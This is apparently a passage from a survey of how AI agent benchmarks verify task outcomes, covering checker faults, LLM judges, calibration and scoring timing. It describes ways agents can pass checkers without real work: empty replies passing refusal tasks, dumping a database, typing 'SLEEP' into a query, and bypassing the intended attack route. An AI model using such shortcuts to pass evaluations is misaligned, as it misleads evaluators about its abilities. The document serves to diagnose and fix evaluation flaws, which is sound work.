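Checking only the overall verdict before a trial can miss a faulty reset. If the reset has left Ana's credit at 40, the shop task still does not pass at the start, because order 17 has not been returned, so the trial goes ahead. The agent correctly adds 40, which brings the balance to 80, and the checker fails the agent. An evaluator who checked each condition separately before the trial would notice that the credit condition was already met.

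In some tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged. For example, a customer may ask an airline for a refund that its policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. The expected final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that never replied would also match it. These tasks need a check outside the database, such as whether the agent told the customer about the refusal.

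The same goes for tasks that only ask for information. For these, the study's checkers score the answer in the agent's final message, or the web address if the task was to find a page. P is empty for these tasks, so the full pass rule would also fail an agent that changed anything while looking for the answer. The study's checkers do not apply this part of the rule, so its researchers had to search the logs for unrequested writes.

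Comparing free text is error-prone. A strict comparison may reject "34 degrees" when the expected answer is "34°C", and a lenient one may accept "33 or 34" because it contains the right number. Wu and colleagues avoid this by having the agent enter its answer in a form on the simulated phone. Each field accepts one type of value, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list, and shows a hint about the format. The answer becomes part of the phone's state, and the checker can compare it by type, allowing a small tolerance for numbers.

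The form adds work for the agent, which gets 15 extra steps to fill it in. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. This may hold back weaker models in particular. On 12 tasks, a small model passed 2.1% of the time before training when it had to use the form in the simulator, and 25.0% on a real phone, where it could answer freely. After training, it passed 79.2% of the time in the simulator and 83.3% on the phone. The form is probably not the only cause of the gap before training. The researchers chose these tasks partly because the untrained model rarely passed them in the simulator, so we should expect it to do better elsewhere.

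### Finding state in desktop applications

An evaluator can query the database where a web shop keeps its records, but desktop applications store their state in many different places, and some of it never appears on the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate checkers for such applications automatically. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks across 33 applications, including browsers, office programs, and image and music editors.

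For each application, a coding agent lists the kinds of state that a program could inspect and chooses the most reliable way to read each one:

- For a browser, this may be the debugging interface that browsers provide for developers.
- For an office document, it may be LibreOffice's own programming interface or the saved file.
- For settings and history, it is often a small database in the user's profile.
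- Some applications also answer requests from other programs, or describe their windows for screen readers.

For each application, the coding agent then writes about 18 short commands that return this information in a structured form. A task uses about seven checks on average, and the agent succeeds only if all of them pass. Wei and colleagues also report the average share of checks passed. GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of checks on average but fully completed only 68.3% of tasks.

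A spreadsheet example shows why the checker reads the application's data instead of a screenshot. The agent was asked to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells, but it typed "alpha beta" into one. The text spilled over into the next cell, so the screen looked almost right, but the workbook data shows what each cell contains.

Most of the checks test conditions on particular records, and some count items to catch extra changes. In one task, the agent arranges a piano piece for four instruments and adds staccato marks to the last four cello notes "and nowhere else". The checker requires the score to contain exactly four staccato marks. A count like this can't detect changes to anything else, such as the deletion of an unrelated file.

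Before scoring, the host also tries to save the open file in applications where that matters, so an agent that edits a document correctly but doesn't save it may still pass. This avoids failing good work on a technicality, but it makes it hard to test whether an agent followed an explicit instruction to save.

#### Testing the checkers

Wei and colleagues test the checkers in two stages. In the first, each command runs against the real application, with examples that should pass and examples that should fail. The tests include edge cases such as a missing file or an application that is not running. If a command fails these tests, the coding agent repairs and retests it until it is reliable.

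The second stage uses real runs. A strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks for each application, and the evaluator saves the final state of each run. A language model judges every condition from the screenshots and the record of the run, while the checker tests the same conditions on the saved state. Where they disagree, the system determines whether the agent or the checker was at fault. The system may then change the checker and its documentation, but not the run, the task or the expected outcome.

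This procedure found a false fail in the checker for darktable, a program for organizing photographs. The agent had correctly imported three pictures, rated them and given them a new tag. The checker marked four of the ten conditions as failed, all concerning the tag, because it looked for tag names in one database file and darktable now keeps them in another. The query produced an error, which the checker counted as a failed condition. If it had reported the error separately, the fault would have been obvious. After the repair, all ten conditions passed on the same preserved state.

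The checker and the language model disagreed on 159 of 450 such tasks. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to the checker and repaired 68 within three attempts. The researchers then compared the checkers with human judgments of 120 runs. The checkers agreed with the humans on about 85% of the runs before the repairs and 94% (113 runs) after them. A language model agreed with the humans on 95 of the same runs.

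The second stage can find a fault only where the checker and the language model disagree, so if both accept a bad result, the checker is not repaired. A mistaken language model could also lead the system to change a correct checker, and only the step that decides which of the two was wrong protects against this. The higher agreement with humans suggests that the repairs did more good than harm.

In a drawing program, a checker can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that had at least one condition a checker could not verify. This keeps the benchmark deterministic but limits it to tasks whose results a program can inspect.

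### When the records do not settle the outcome

In many tasks, the result is the text the agent writes. If an agent has to tell a customer that a quiet room is subject to availability, a checker can confirm from the database that the agent sent a message, but no simple comparison can confirm that the message included this condition. An exact match would reject nearly every good answer because there are many ways to word one.

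*ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, deals with this by separating the parts of an action that a program can compare from those that need interpretation. ARE is a platform for simulated environments, and its benchmark, Gaia2, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone. The platform labels every tool as a read tool, such as one that searches emails, or a write tool, such as one that sends them. The checker compares only the agent's write actions with reference actions that people specified for the scenario.

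Each write action has arguments, the values that the agent supplies when it calls a tool. Depending on the type of argument, the checker either compares it by exact match, which ARE calls a hard check, or gives it to a language model, which is a soft check. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to ask his mother for the password to the family's streaming account. The recipient suits a hard check because only one contact is his mother, while the wording suits a soft check because "Could you send me the streaming password?" and "What's our password for films?" make the same request.

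ARE compares the agent's write actions rather than final states, which helps when the environment changes by itself. In Gaia2, time passes while the agent works, and friends may send messages. The final state can therefore include changes made by others, and a checker that compared it with the starting state would have to separate those changes from the agent's.

But this brings back the problem of valid alternatives. One agent might move a calendar appointment while another deletes it and creates a new one, and both can end with the same calendar. An agent that makes a mistake and corrects it takes extra actions, even if the final state is correct.

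A soft check also reintroduces language-model errors. Wu and colleagues measured these errors when they tested agents on a real phone, where they could not read the apps' data and had to use a language model as judge. They reviewed 118 runs by hand and found that the model had misjudged 12, accepting eight failures and rejecting four successes. A second model also misjudged 12, though not all the same ones, so the errors were not limited to one model.

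In those tests, the judge had to decide from screenshots whether the whole task was complete. In a soft check, it decides something much narrower, such as whether one sentence in a message asks for a password, after the checker has determined who received the message. Microsoft's ThinkingBox similarly asks its judge narrow questions about what the agent told the customer. Using the judge only for points that can't be checked against a record limits how much of the verdict depends on it, although the judge is still not deterministic.

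### Inferring a state where no backend exists

All these methods need an environment with real records. Companies often want to test an agent before its tools are finished, when there is no database to inspect. Chuang and colleagues designed their method for this situation. Their language model infers a database state, which they call a proxy state.

Each test begins with a written scenario that gives the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting state of the system, the expected final state and the expected behavior of the agent. If the customer wants to add $100 to an account and has a valid means of payment, the expected balance is $100 higher. Several language models then work together:

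1. One plays the customer.
2. Others act as the tools and answer the agent's requests using the current proxy state.
3. A state tracker updates the proxy state after each tool call. It changes a value only if the tool reported success.
4. A judge compares the final proxy state and the conversation with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

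The tracker rereads the whole history at every step. If it only updated its previous description, one early mistake could carry through to the end.

The figure of more than 90% agreement with human experts covers both this judge and a second one, which looks for invented information. The second judge found some in the simulated tools' answers in 1.33% of runs and in the simulated customer's messages in 0.67%. These low rates depend on detailed scenarios. When the researchers deleted some of the facts from the scenarios, both rates rose steadily because the models made up the missing details.

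This approach keeps the form of the pass rule but has no independent evidence to apply it to. If a tool wrongly reported that Ana had received her credit, the proxy state would show the credit too. Likewise, if the agent's request also cancels order 18 as a side effect and the simulated tool does not mention it, the proxy state still lists order 18 as delivered. The checker can find nothing hidden from the agent except facts already written into the scenario.

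The verdict is also no longer deterministic. By default, the same model also fills the roles of the customer, the tools, the tracker and the judges, so a misunderstanding in one role may recur in another. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They use "verifiable" to mean that people can audit the structured record, not that the verdict rests on deterministic ground truth.

Agreement above 90% between the judge and the experts may be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it offers less support for small differences. In the same study, one training method raised a model's completion rate from 65.64% to 77.34%, and another raised it only to 67.11%. The second gain, about 1.5 percentage points, is much smaller than the share of runs on which the judge and the experts could disagree, so it could come from better work or from answers that the judge happened to score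 higher.

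## Errors in the checker and how to find them

A deterministic checker can be wrong in the same way every time. If it reads the wrong order in the shop's database, it does so in every trial and for every model, so a hundred repetitions produce a stable but wrong score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that for τ-bench, OSWorld and the programming benchmark SWE-bench, it is an open question whether the checker's rule captures what the task was meant to test.

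A false pass is a verdict of success on a failed task, and a false fail is a verdict of failure on a completed one. Either can come from a wrong rule, or from a right rule that the checker applies to the wrong state. In the shop, the four combinations might look like this:

| | False pass | False fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The checker tests order 17 but not the credit, so an agent that never paid Ana passes | The checker demands a single credit of 40, so an agent that issued two credits of 20 fails |
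| Right rule, wrong state | The checker reads a database in which the reference solution has already run | The checker reads a backup from before the agent started |

An evaluator can often find a wrong rule by reading the task and the checking code side by side. It is harder to discover that the checker read the wrong state, because the code looks correct and the evaluator has to establish what the database contained at the moment of scoring. This error is also harder to repair. An evaluator can apply a corrected rule to saved states, but the state the agent left may no longer exist if the checker read a different one. A checker can also read the right database before an operation has finished, which the next section covers.

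### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular benchmarks against a checklist of common faults. They found that seven had flaws that could make a verdict differ from the true outcome of the task.

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Since the correct outcome is an unchanged database, an agent that returns an empty response passes all of these tasks and scores 38% on the airline set. In a 2025 talk on the work, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu gives a score of 35% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model.

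An agent that does nothing scores about 38% on the airline tasks, so a score near that is weak evidence that an agent can handle airline bookings at all. Reporting the do-nothing score alongside the others lets readers see this. A competent agent's score isn't 38 points too high, though, because it earns those passes by applying the rules.

On another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the checker accepts any reply that contains specific text from the database. An agent that prints the whole database passes these too, which raises the score it can get on airline tasks without real work to 40%.

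Zhu and colleagues found a different wrong rule in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause with a SLEEP command and infers its contents from the delay. The checker searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This error inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. On another attack, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could contact the target server directly instead of making the web application do it.

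Wrong rules can also produce false fails. Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the benchmark's release. Many of the checkers looked for page elements that had moved or disappeared. This lowered the measured success rate of an agent called UI-TARS on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

For checkers that compare states, the checklist requires the expected result to include every valid final state and the comparison to cover records the task should not change. The expected state must also be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it. Tasks whose correct outcome is no change do not meet this last requirement.

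Language models can help find such faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, checker and environment settings together and has it look for contradictions. The model found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed several times, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instruction asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a text notation for chemical structures, but the checker looked for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would have failed.

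On 50 tasks from the biology benchmark BIXBench, five models together found 83.3% of the 24 issues that experts had identified independently, for less than $15. Tu and colleagues did not establish how many of the models' additional findings were real defects, so they treat the models' findings as leads for a person to check. Their main procedure reads the files without running the agent or the checker, so it can miss faults that appear only when the parts run together.

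### A reward function that changes what it grades

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a fault of that kind in τ-bench. Chen tested four models on 30 retail tasks, with each of six models playing the customer in both English and Chinese. Chen ran each combination three times, for a total of 4,320 runs.

τ-bench's reward function, the program that compares the agent's database with the reference one, builds the reference version in the same environment that it is grading:

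1. When the session ends, the function computes a hash of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database to the starting state and performs the reference actions.
3. It hashes the result, compares the two hashes and returns a correct verdict.
4. It finishes without restoring the agent's version, so the database now contains the reference solution.

The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it uses the verdict from step 3 and never reads the database again. Chen's host scored each run separately after the session had ended, so it read the database after step 4 and compared the reference solution with itself. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to τ-bench and the second reading to the host, and does not claim that scores from τ-bench's own runner are too high.

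In the shop, an agent could say goodbye without touching either order, and the second reading would still show order 17 returned and Ana's credit at 40. Chen constructed a τ-bench run in which the agent did this, and the run passed the database check.

Chen could not repeat the 4,320 runs because the company serving the models offered no way to fix the randomness or the model version. But the logs contained every tool call, so Chen replayed the calls on a clean database and scored the state they produced. Two results suggest the replay was faithful. All 33,402 tool responses matched the logged ones character for character. Runs that ended at the step limit never triggered the fault, and the replay reproduced the original verdicts on all 137 of them.

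The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. To succeed, a run must pass this check and the agent must also tell the customer certain information. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with 1,244 successes becoming failures and no failures becoming successes.

The correction also changed the order of the agents:

| Agent | Faulty scoring | Corrected scoring | Change (points) |
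|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). Its original lead of 0.28 points was too small to establish that it was the best. The 1.2-point difference between the top two agents is still too small to rank them. The fault hid failures, so it inflated the scores of the two weakest agents most. The median task's score fell by 19.1 points, and the scores of nine of the 30 tasks fell by more than 40.

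### Testing the checker like other software

A checker is a program, so developers can test it before they use it. Chen proposes eight checks. Five are invariants, meaning properties that should hold for every task:

- Scoring a run does not change the state.
- Scoring the same environment twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which the evaluator scores the runs.
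- If the checker meets an error partway through, it restores the state and reports the error.
- After the session ends, the environment still holds the state the agent left, and the record shows no actions after the one that ended the session.

The other three are controls, which use runs whose correct verdict is already known:

- A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, as must one in which the agent says the right things but doesn't make the required changes.
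- The reference solution must pass.
- A reply that uses an accepted alternative spelling must pass.

An evaluator needs both controls and invariants. A checker that passes every run may still leave the state unchanged and give the same verdict each time, so only a control would expose it. A checker can also judge every control correctly but leave the database in the wrong state, as τ-bench's reward function does, and only an invariant would reveal that.

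To measure how well the eight checks work, Chen put faults into checkers. The faults had 21 variants in seven classes, such as ignoring the database or never restoring it. Chen tried each variant on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain, for a total of 63 combinations. The faulty checker behaved measurably differently from the correct one in 57 of these, and the checks detected 54 of the 57. They raised no false alarm on the repaired checker.

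All three misses involved the same fault, a checker that suppresses its own internal errors. The invariant about errors can test what happens after an error only if the error is visible, so the test recorded each case as "not applicable" instead of a violation.

The result of 54 out of 57 is encouraging, but it does not show how many unknown faults the checks would find, because Chen designed all the faults and the retail and airline tasks share the same scoring code. The most useful check was the control in which the agent accomplishes nothing. It was the only check to detect 15 of the combinations. On tasks where the agent should refuse a request, this control has to test the reply.

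Chen also tried the method on AppWorld, without success. The second control needs the final state that the reference solution produces, but AppWorld creates that state only inside its own run loop, and Chen could not rebuild it from the recorded calls. The three of 21 tasks that seemed usable were false positives caused by the failed reconstruction. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. This kind of test is possible only if a benchmark lets outside software create the reference state.

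Two of the checks are simple enough to run whenever the code changes. One scores a finished run twice, and the other confirms that the agent's final state is still there after the session ends. Neither requires a language model, a human reviewer or a reference solution, and Chen says either would have caught the τ-bench fault immediately.

### Calibration on prepared final states

Developers can test a checker's rule without running an agent. In this process, known as calibration, they prepare several final states by hand, write down the correct verdict for each, and see whether the checker's verdicts match.

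Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, used it to build DataScope, a benchmark of 96 tasks across 14 phone apps. In each task, the agent must apply an operation to every entry that meets certain conditions and leave similar entries alone. A language model writes the checker for each type of task, and the developers run it on prepared states of five kinds:

- the agent completed everything;
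- it missed a required operation;
- it also changed entries that it should have left alone;
- it left out the work in one of the apps;
- it entered a wrong value.

Each state has an expected verdict and two expected partial scores, one for how many apps the agent finished and one for how accurately it chose the entries. If the checker's output differs from any of these, a person corrects the checker and reruns the whole set until everything matches.

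Calibration detects only errors that the prepared states reveal. If the shop's developers prepare just one successful state, with a single credit of 40, they won't discover that the checker rejects two credits of 20. They should therefore prepare states that result from several valid ways of completing the task, as well as the untouched baseline.

Calibration can also miss faults in how the checker and the host work together. τ-bench's reward function would return the correct verdict if it were given each prepared state directly. To find the fault Chen describes, the developers would have to run the prepared state through the whole procedure, including the end of the session and any later scoring.

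### Reviewing runs that a checker failed

Evaluators can also look for errors in results they already have. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 public runs that the checkers of five benchmarks had marked as failures. For each run, reviewers decided whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected a good result, or the task itself was broken.

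Two language models from different companies judged every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. The human judgments decided these 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. For the other 46 runs, the researchers accepted the verdict both models gave.

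| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Checker wrong | Task broken | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failing verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Another five runs did not contain enough evidence to decide.

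The causes varied. In one WebArena run, the checker rejected the agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery. AssistantBench asks questions about the live web, where broken search engines and CAPTCHAs blocked some agents. WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business system, had no detected errors, although 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of around 10%.

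Every run in the sample had failed, so the review measures only false fails, not false passes, and cannot show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low or too high overall. The 15.3% is also a share of failures, not of all runs. If the checker wrongly rejected 10.7% of an agent's failed runs, the review's average for checker errors, correcting those verdicts would raise a score of 60% by about 4 points and a score of 20% by between 8 and 9.

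### Reporting what the stored evidence supports

Many saved runs contain too little information for a reviewer to decide whether the verdict is right. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (Gao and Zhou, 2026) therefore reports a range instead of a single corrected score. Gao and Zhou review each completed run against a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success. They label the run "Evidence Pass" if the stored files support a claim of success, "Evidence Fail" if they contradict it, and "Unknown" if they do not settle the question.

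If N is the number of runs, P the number labelled Evidence Pass and U the number labelled Unknown, the range is:

[P/N, (P + U)/N]

The lower bound counts unknown runs as failures, and the upper bound counts them as successes. Gao and Zhou reviewed 300 runs of the retail tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. One was unknown and 212 had enough evidence of success, so the bounds are 212/300 (70.7%) and 213/300 (71.0%).

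| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% to 73.3% | 0.0% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |

In AndroidWorld, which tests agents on phones, half of the runs had unknown outcomes because the stored files did not include the phone's state after the agent had finished. The reported score of 61.0% may be correct, but the files are also consistent with a score of 16%. Saving the final state would narrow the range of possible scores without changing the agent or the task.

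Only one τ³-bench run was unknown, but the reported score is 6 points above the upper bound, so missing evidence cannot explain the difference. In 24 runs, the reward did not match the recorded actions. For example, the checker accepted a run in which a required action had failed.

The AppWorld evidence fully supports the reported score under the benchmark's own definition of success, but it doesn't prove that the definition is strict enough. Gao and Zhou found blind spots in AppWorld's checks when they applied stricter standards. Their review was possible where Chen's tests were not because it needs only the files AppWorld already saves, not a newly built reference state. However, it doesn't test how the checker handles a deliberately wrong result.

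The range describes uncertainty about the runs that took place. It is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't measure how much the score might change with other tasks or more trials.

### Checkers written by language models

Writing checkers by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have language models write them. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. A model receives the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task, and it writes a checking program. The evaluator then runs that program on 1,566 hidden examples that it should accept, including alternative solutions, and 3,427 that it should reject, including partial work and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

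The researchers first had to make sure that the original benchmarks' checkers were reliable, since these supplied the correct verdicts. They used six checks:

1. The original checker must agree with the intended verdict on every example.
2. It must give the same verdict when it runs again from the same reset state.
3. Every recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact example and version of the checker.
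4. Two examples that give the checker identical information must not have opposite verdicts.
5. The examples must expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. If someone alters one condition in the checker, at least one example must receive a different verdict.

This screening removed 45 of the 267 original tasks because of faults in the benchmarks. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal. For 35 of those 37, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Agreement with an existing checker is therefore limited evidence that a new one is right.

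Yin and colleagues compare the 19 models by adding the percentage of valid solutions that a checker accepts to the percentage of invalid ones that it rejects, then subtracting 100. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. The models scored from 10.6 to 62.1. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

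Every model rejected invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) more reliably than it accepted valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). The gap was widest on tasks that depend on an environment's state, where the average model's checkers accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions, compared with 79.2% on tasks that check only the agent's tool calls.

A high rejection rate can be misleading because the checker may also reject valid solutions. On the state tasks, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attempts to fool them, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. In an analysis of nine models, checkers that rejected every example of their task produced 88% to 96% of the false fails.

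Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers in detail. One, for a banking task, had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query for looking up a customer's disputes. It rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that query. Another identified office products by keyword and did not count headphones among them.

The models had tested their own checkers, but the tests did not expose these faults. In eight cases, the model tried only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, it never got a valid solution to pass and submitted the checker anyway. The researchers chose these 16 cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the cases show how such faults arise but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

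Wei and colleagues had better results in OpenComputer, where generated checkers agreed with human judgments on 94% of runs after repair. The two figures measure different things, but OpenComputer's coding agent also had more information, because it could test each command in the real application and compare verdicts on saved runs.

Carrying out the task before writing the checker can also help. For a retail exchange in VerifierBench, Claude Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code performed the exchange in the environment to obtain the expected final state. Its checker accepted all nine valid solutions. In a different host, the same model based its checker on an exchange it had never successfully carried out, and that checker accepted none of the nine. Both checkers rejected all eight invalid solutions, so testing them only on invalid solutions would not have revealed the difference.

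## When an outcome is final and when two runs are separate

In one variant of the shop task, the agent correctly requests Ana's credit, but the credit is still queued when the trial ends. A checker that applies the right rule to the right database fails the trial, even though Ana receives her 40 a minute later. If the next trial uses the same shop, the late credit may also appear in that trial.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, treat these as two problems and define a condition for each:

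- Outcome finality: no later event can change the result that the evaluator claims.
- Cross-unit separation: no run can change another run's relevant starting conditions or its outcome.

The "unit" is whatever the evaluator counts as one observation, normally one trial. An evaluator can give a trial a definite pass or fail only if its outcome is final, and can count each trial on its own in an average only if the trials are separate.

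### Either condition can hold without the other

The queued credit can produce all four combinations:

| | Trials are separate | Trials are not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome is final | The checker waits until the credit arrives. The next trial uses a new copy of the shop. | The checker waits until the credit arrives. The next trial uses the same shop, where Ana already has 40. |
| Outcome is not final | The checker scores while the credit is still in the queue. The next trial uses a new copy of the shop. | The checker scores while the credit is still in the queue. The credit then arrives in the same shop during the next trial. |

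In the last case, one late credit can make the verdicts on two trials wrong. The first trial is marked as a failure although the agent did its work, and the credit then distorts the result of the second, just as one left over from a faulty reset would.

Resetting the shop between the trials may not keep them separate. If the evaluator sets Ana's balance back to 0 while the first credit is still in the queue, the credit will change the balance again after the reset. A reset of shared records protects the next trial only if no pending operation can still change those records.

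### Finality depends on the claim

"Ana has the credit when the agent stops", "Ana receives the credit within 24 hours" and "Ana receives the credit eventually" are different outcomes. If her balance is 0 when the agent stops, the first claim is false and stays false even if the credit arrives a second later, but the other two may still turn out to be true. The evaluator therefore has to declare in advance which outcome the score represents and over what period. Other activity in the shop, such as customers placing orders, can continue as long as it can't affect the result.

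A step limit can be ambiguous in the same way. The limit is part of the task if the claim is that the agent succeeds within 30 actions. But if the evaluator merely chose to stop watching after 30 actions, work the agent has already started may still succeed or fail.

The evaluator does not always have to wait for pending work. Let v(s) be the checker's verdict on state s, and let R be the set of states the environment could be in when the declared period ends. The verdict at the endpoint is final if

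v(s) = v(s_T) for every s in R

When only the credit is pending, R includes a state where Ana has 40 and one where she has 0. The two states get different verdicts, so the outcome is not final. But if the agent has also cancelled order 18, and nothing in the queue can restore it, the trial fails whether or not the credit arrives. The evaluator can then record the failure immediately.

### Idle processes and work in transit

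Computer scientists call a version of this problem termination detection. In a distributed system, several processes, often on different machines, work on one job and send each other messages. A process with nothing to do is idle, but a message in transit can set it working again, so the job is finished only when every process is idle and no messages are in transit.

One method keeps track of the messages with simple arithmetic:

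1. The process that starts the job holds a weight of 1.
2. A process that sends a message gives it part of its own weight, and the receiver adds that part to whatever it holds.
3. A process that becomes idle sends all its weight back to the starting process.
4. The job is finished when the starting process is idle and its weight is 1 again.

If the starting process holds only 3/4, the missing 1/4 is with a process that is still working or a message that is still travelling.

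After the endpoint of the shop task, the agent is like an idle process and the queued credit is like a message in transit. The host can detect that the agent has stopped, but the queue belongs to a service that the host might not monitor. The weight method would work only if every service took part, and a payment company is unlikely to do that for a benchmark. The evaluator therefore needs another way to find out what happened to each operation, such as looking up a job number.

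Work in transit can also mislead a checker that reads several records one after another. Suppose the shop pays store credit out of a refund budget. The checker reads Ana's balance, which is 0. The queue then moves the 40 from the budget to her balance, and the checker reads the budget, which is now 40 lower. Together, the two readings make the money appear to have vanished, although the shop was never in that state.

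### The replay experiment

Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both problems in an experiment without a language model. They replayed fixed tool calls in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, so any difference in the results had to come from the evaluator's choices. A small local service acknowledged each write request, then applied the write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran 200 trials for each scoring method, 50 at each delay.

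They compared three ways of scoring:

- Snapshot scoring reads the service's state at the endpoint, as soon as the service has acknowledged the request.
- Reconciliation waits until the write has succeeded, failed or definitely been cancelled.
- Verified cancellation cancels any pending write, confirms that it can no longer take effect, and then scores.

| Scoring policy | Successes with no delay | Successes with a delay | Total |
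|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 50 of 200 |
| Reconciliation | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 | 200 of 200 |
| Verified cancellation | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 50 of 200 |

Snapshot scoring and verified cancellation give the same total for different reasons. Snapshot scoring counted the delayed writes as failures, although they would all have succeeded a fraction of a second later. Under verified cancellation, the writes did fail, because the evaluator stopped them. Cancellation makes the verdict final by changing the outcome, so a real agent could fail a task it would otherwise have completed. In a control where writes finished before the tool call returned, the verdict at the endpoint matched the later verdict in all 600 trials.

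The second part of the experiment used pairs of runs. Run A requested a delayed write. Run B then began with fresh task data, set the service to its own starting value, and succeeded if that value was still there when the evaluator scored the run.

| Arrangement | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| A and B share the service | 150 of 200 |
| A and B share the service, but B runs first | 0 of 200 |
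| A and B store their values under different names | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset between A and B | 0 of 200 |
| A writes nothing | 0 of 200 |

In the verified reset, the evaluator waited for A's write to finish, restored the service's starting value and checked it before B began. Waiting matters because B's setup could overwrite A's write only if that write was already in place. On the shared service, this was the case in the 50 pairs with no delay, so A did not affect B. In the other 150 pairs, the setup ran too early, and A's write then replaced the value it had set.

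Casheekar and Tangirala also counted each connected pair as one unit. This reduced 400 rows of results to 200 units, but A still changed B in 150 of them. Grouping the runs corrects the count, but B's result still does not measure how an agent would do from a fresh start.

The researchers imposed the delays and the sharing, so these numbers are not rates for real benchmarks. The figure is 150 in 200 because three of the four delays were longer than zero. The experiment shows that changing the scoring time or the handling of shared state can change a result even when the agent's actions stay the same.

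### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the papers and official documentation of ten published benchmarks to see whether readers could detect such problems. For each benchmark, they recorded whether the sources explain what happens to unfinished work before scoring, what the evaluator resets or deliberately keeps, and why the runs count as separate. "Explicit" means a source states the rule and what it covers, and "partial" means the scope or the evidence is incomplete.

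| Benchmark | Unfinished work | Reset or deliberate retention | Evidence of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| WorkArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| OSWorld | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| SWE-bench | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |
| τ-bench | Not applicable | Explicit | Explicit |
| ToolSandbox | Not applicable | Explicit | Partial |
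| TheAgentCompany | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| RE-Bench | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| Cybench | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| AgentCanary | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |

Eight of the ten clearly document a reset or a decision to keep state, but six do not report how they deal with unfinished work. In RE-Bench, which tests agents on AI research tasks, agents can start long computations and background processes, but the sources do not explain what happens to these when time runs out. The issue does not arise in τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because their tools are Python functions that change the relevant state without background work.

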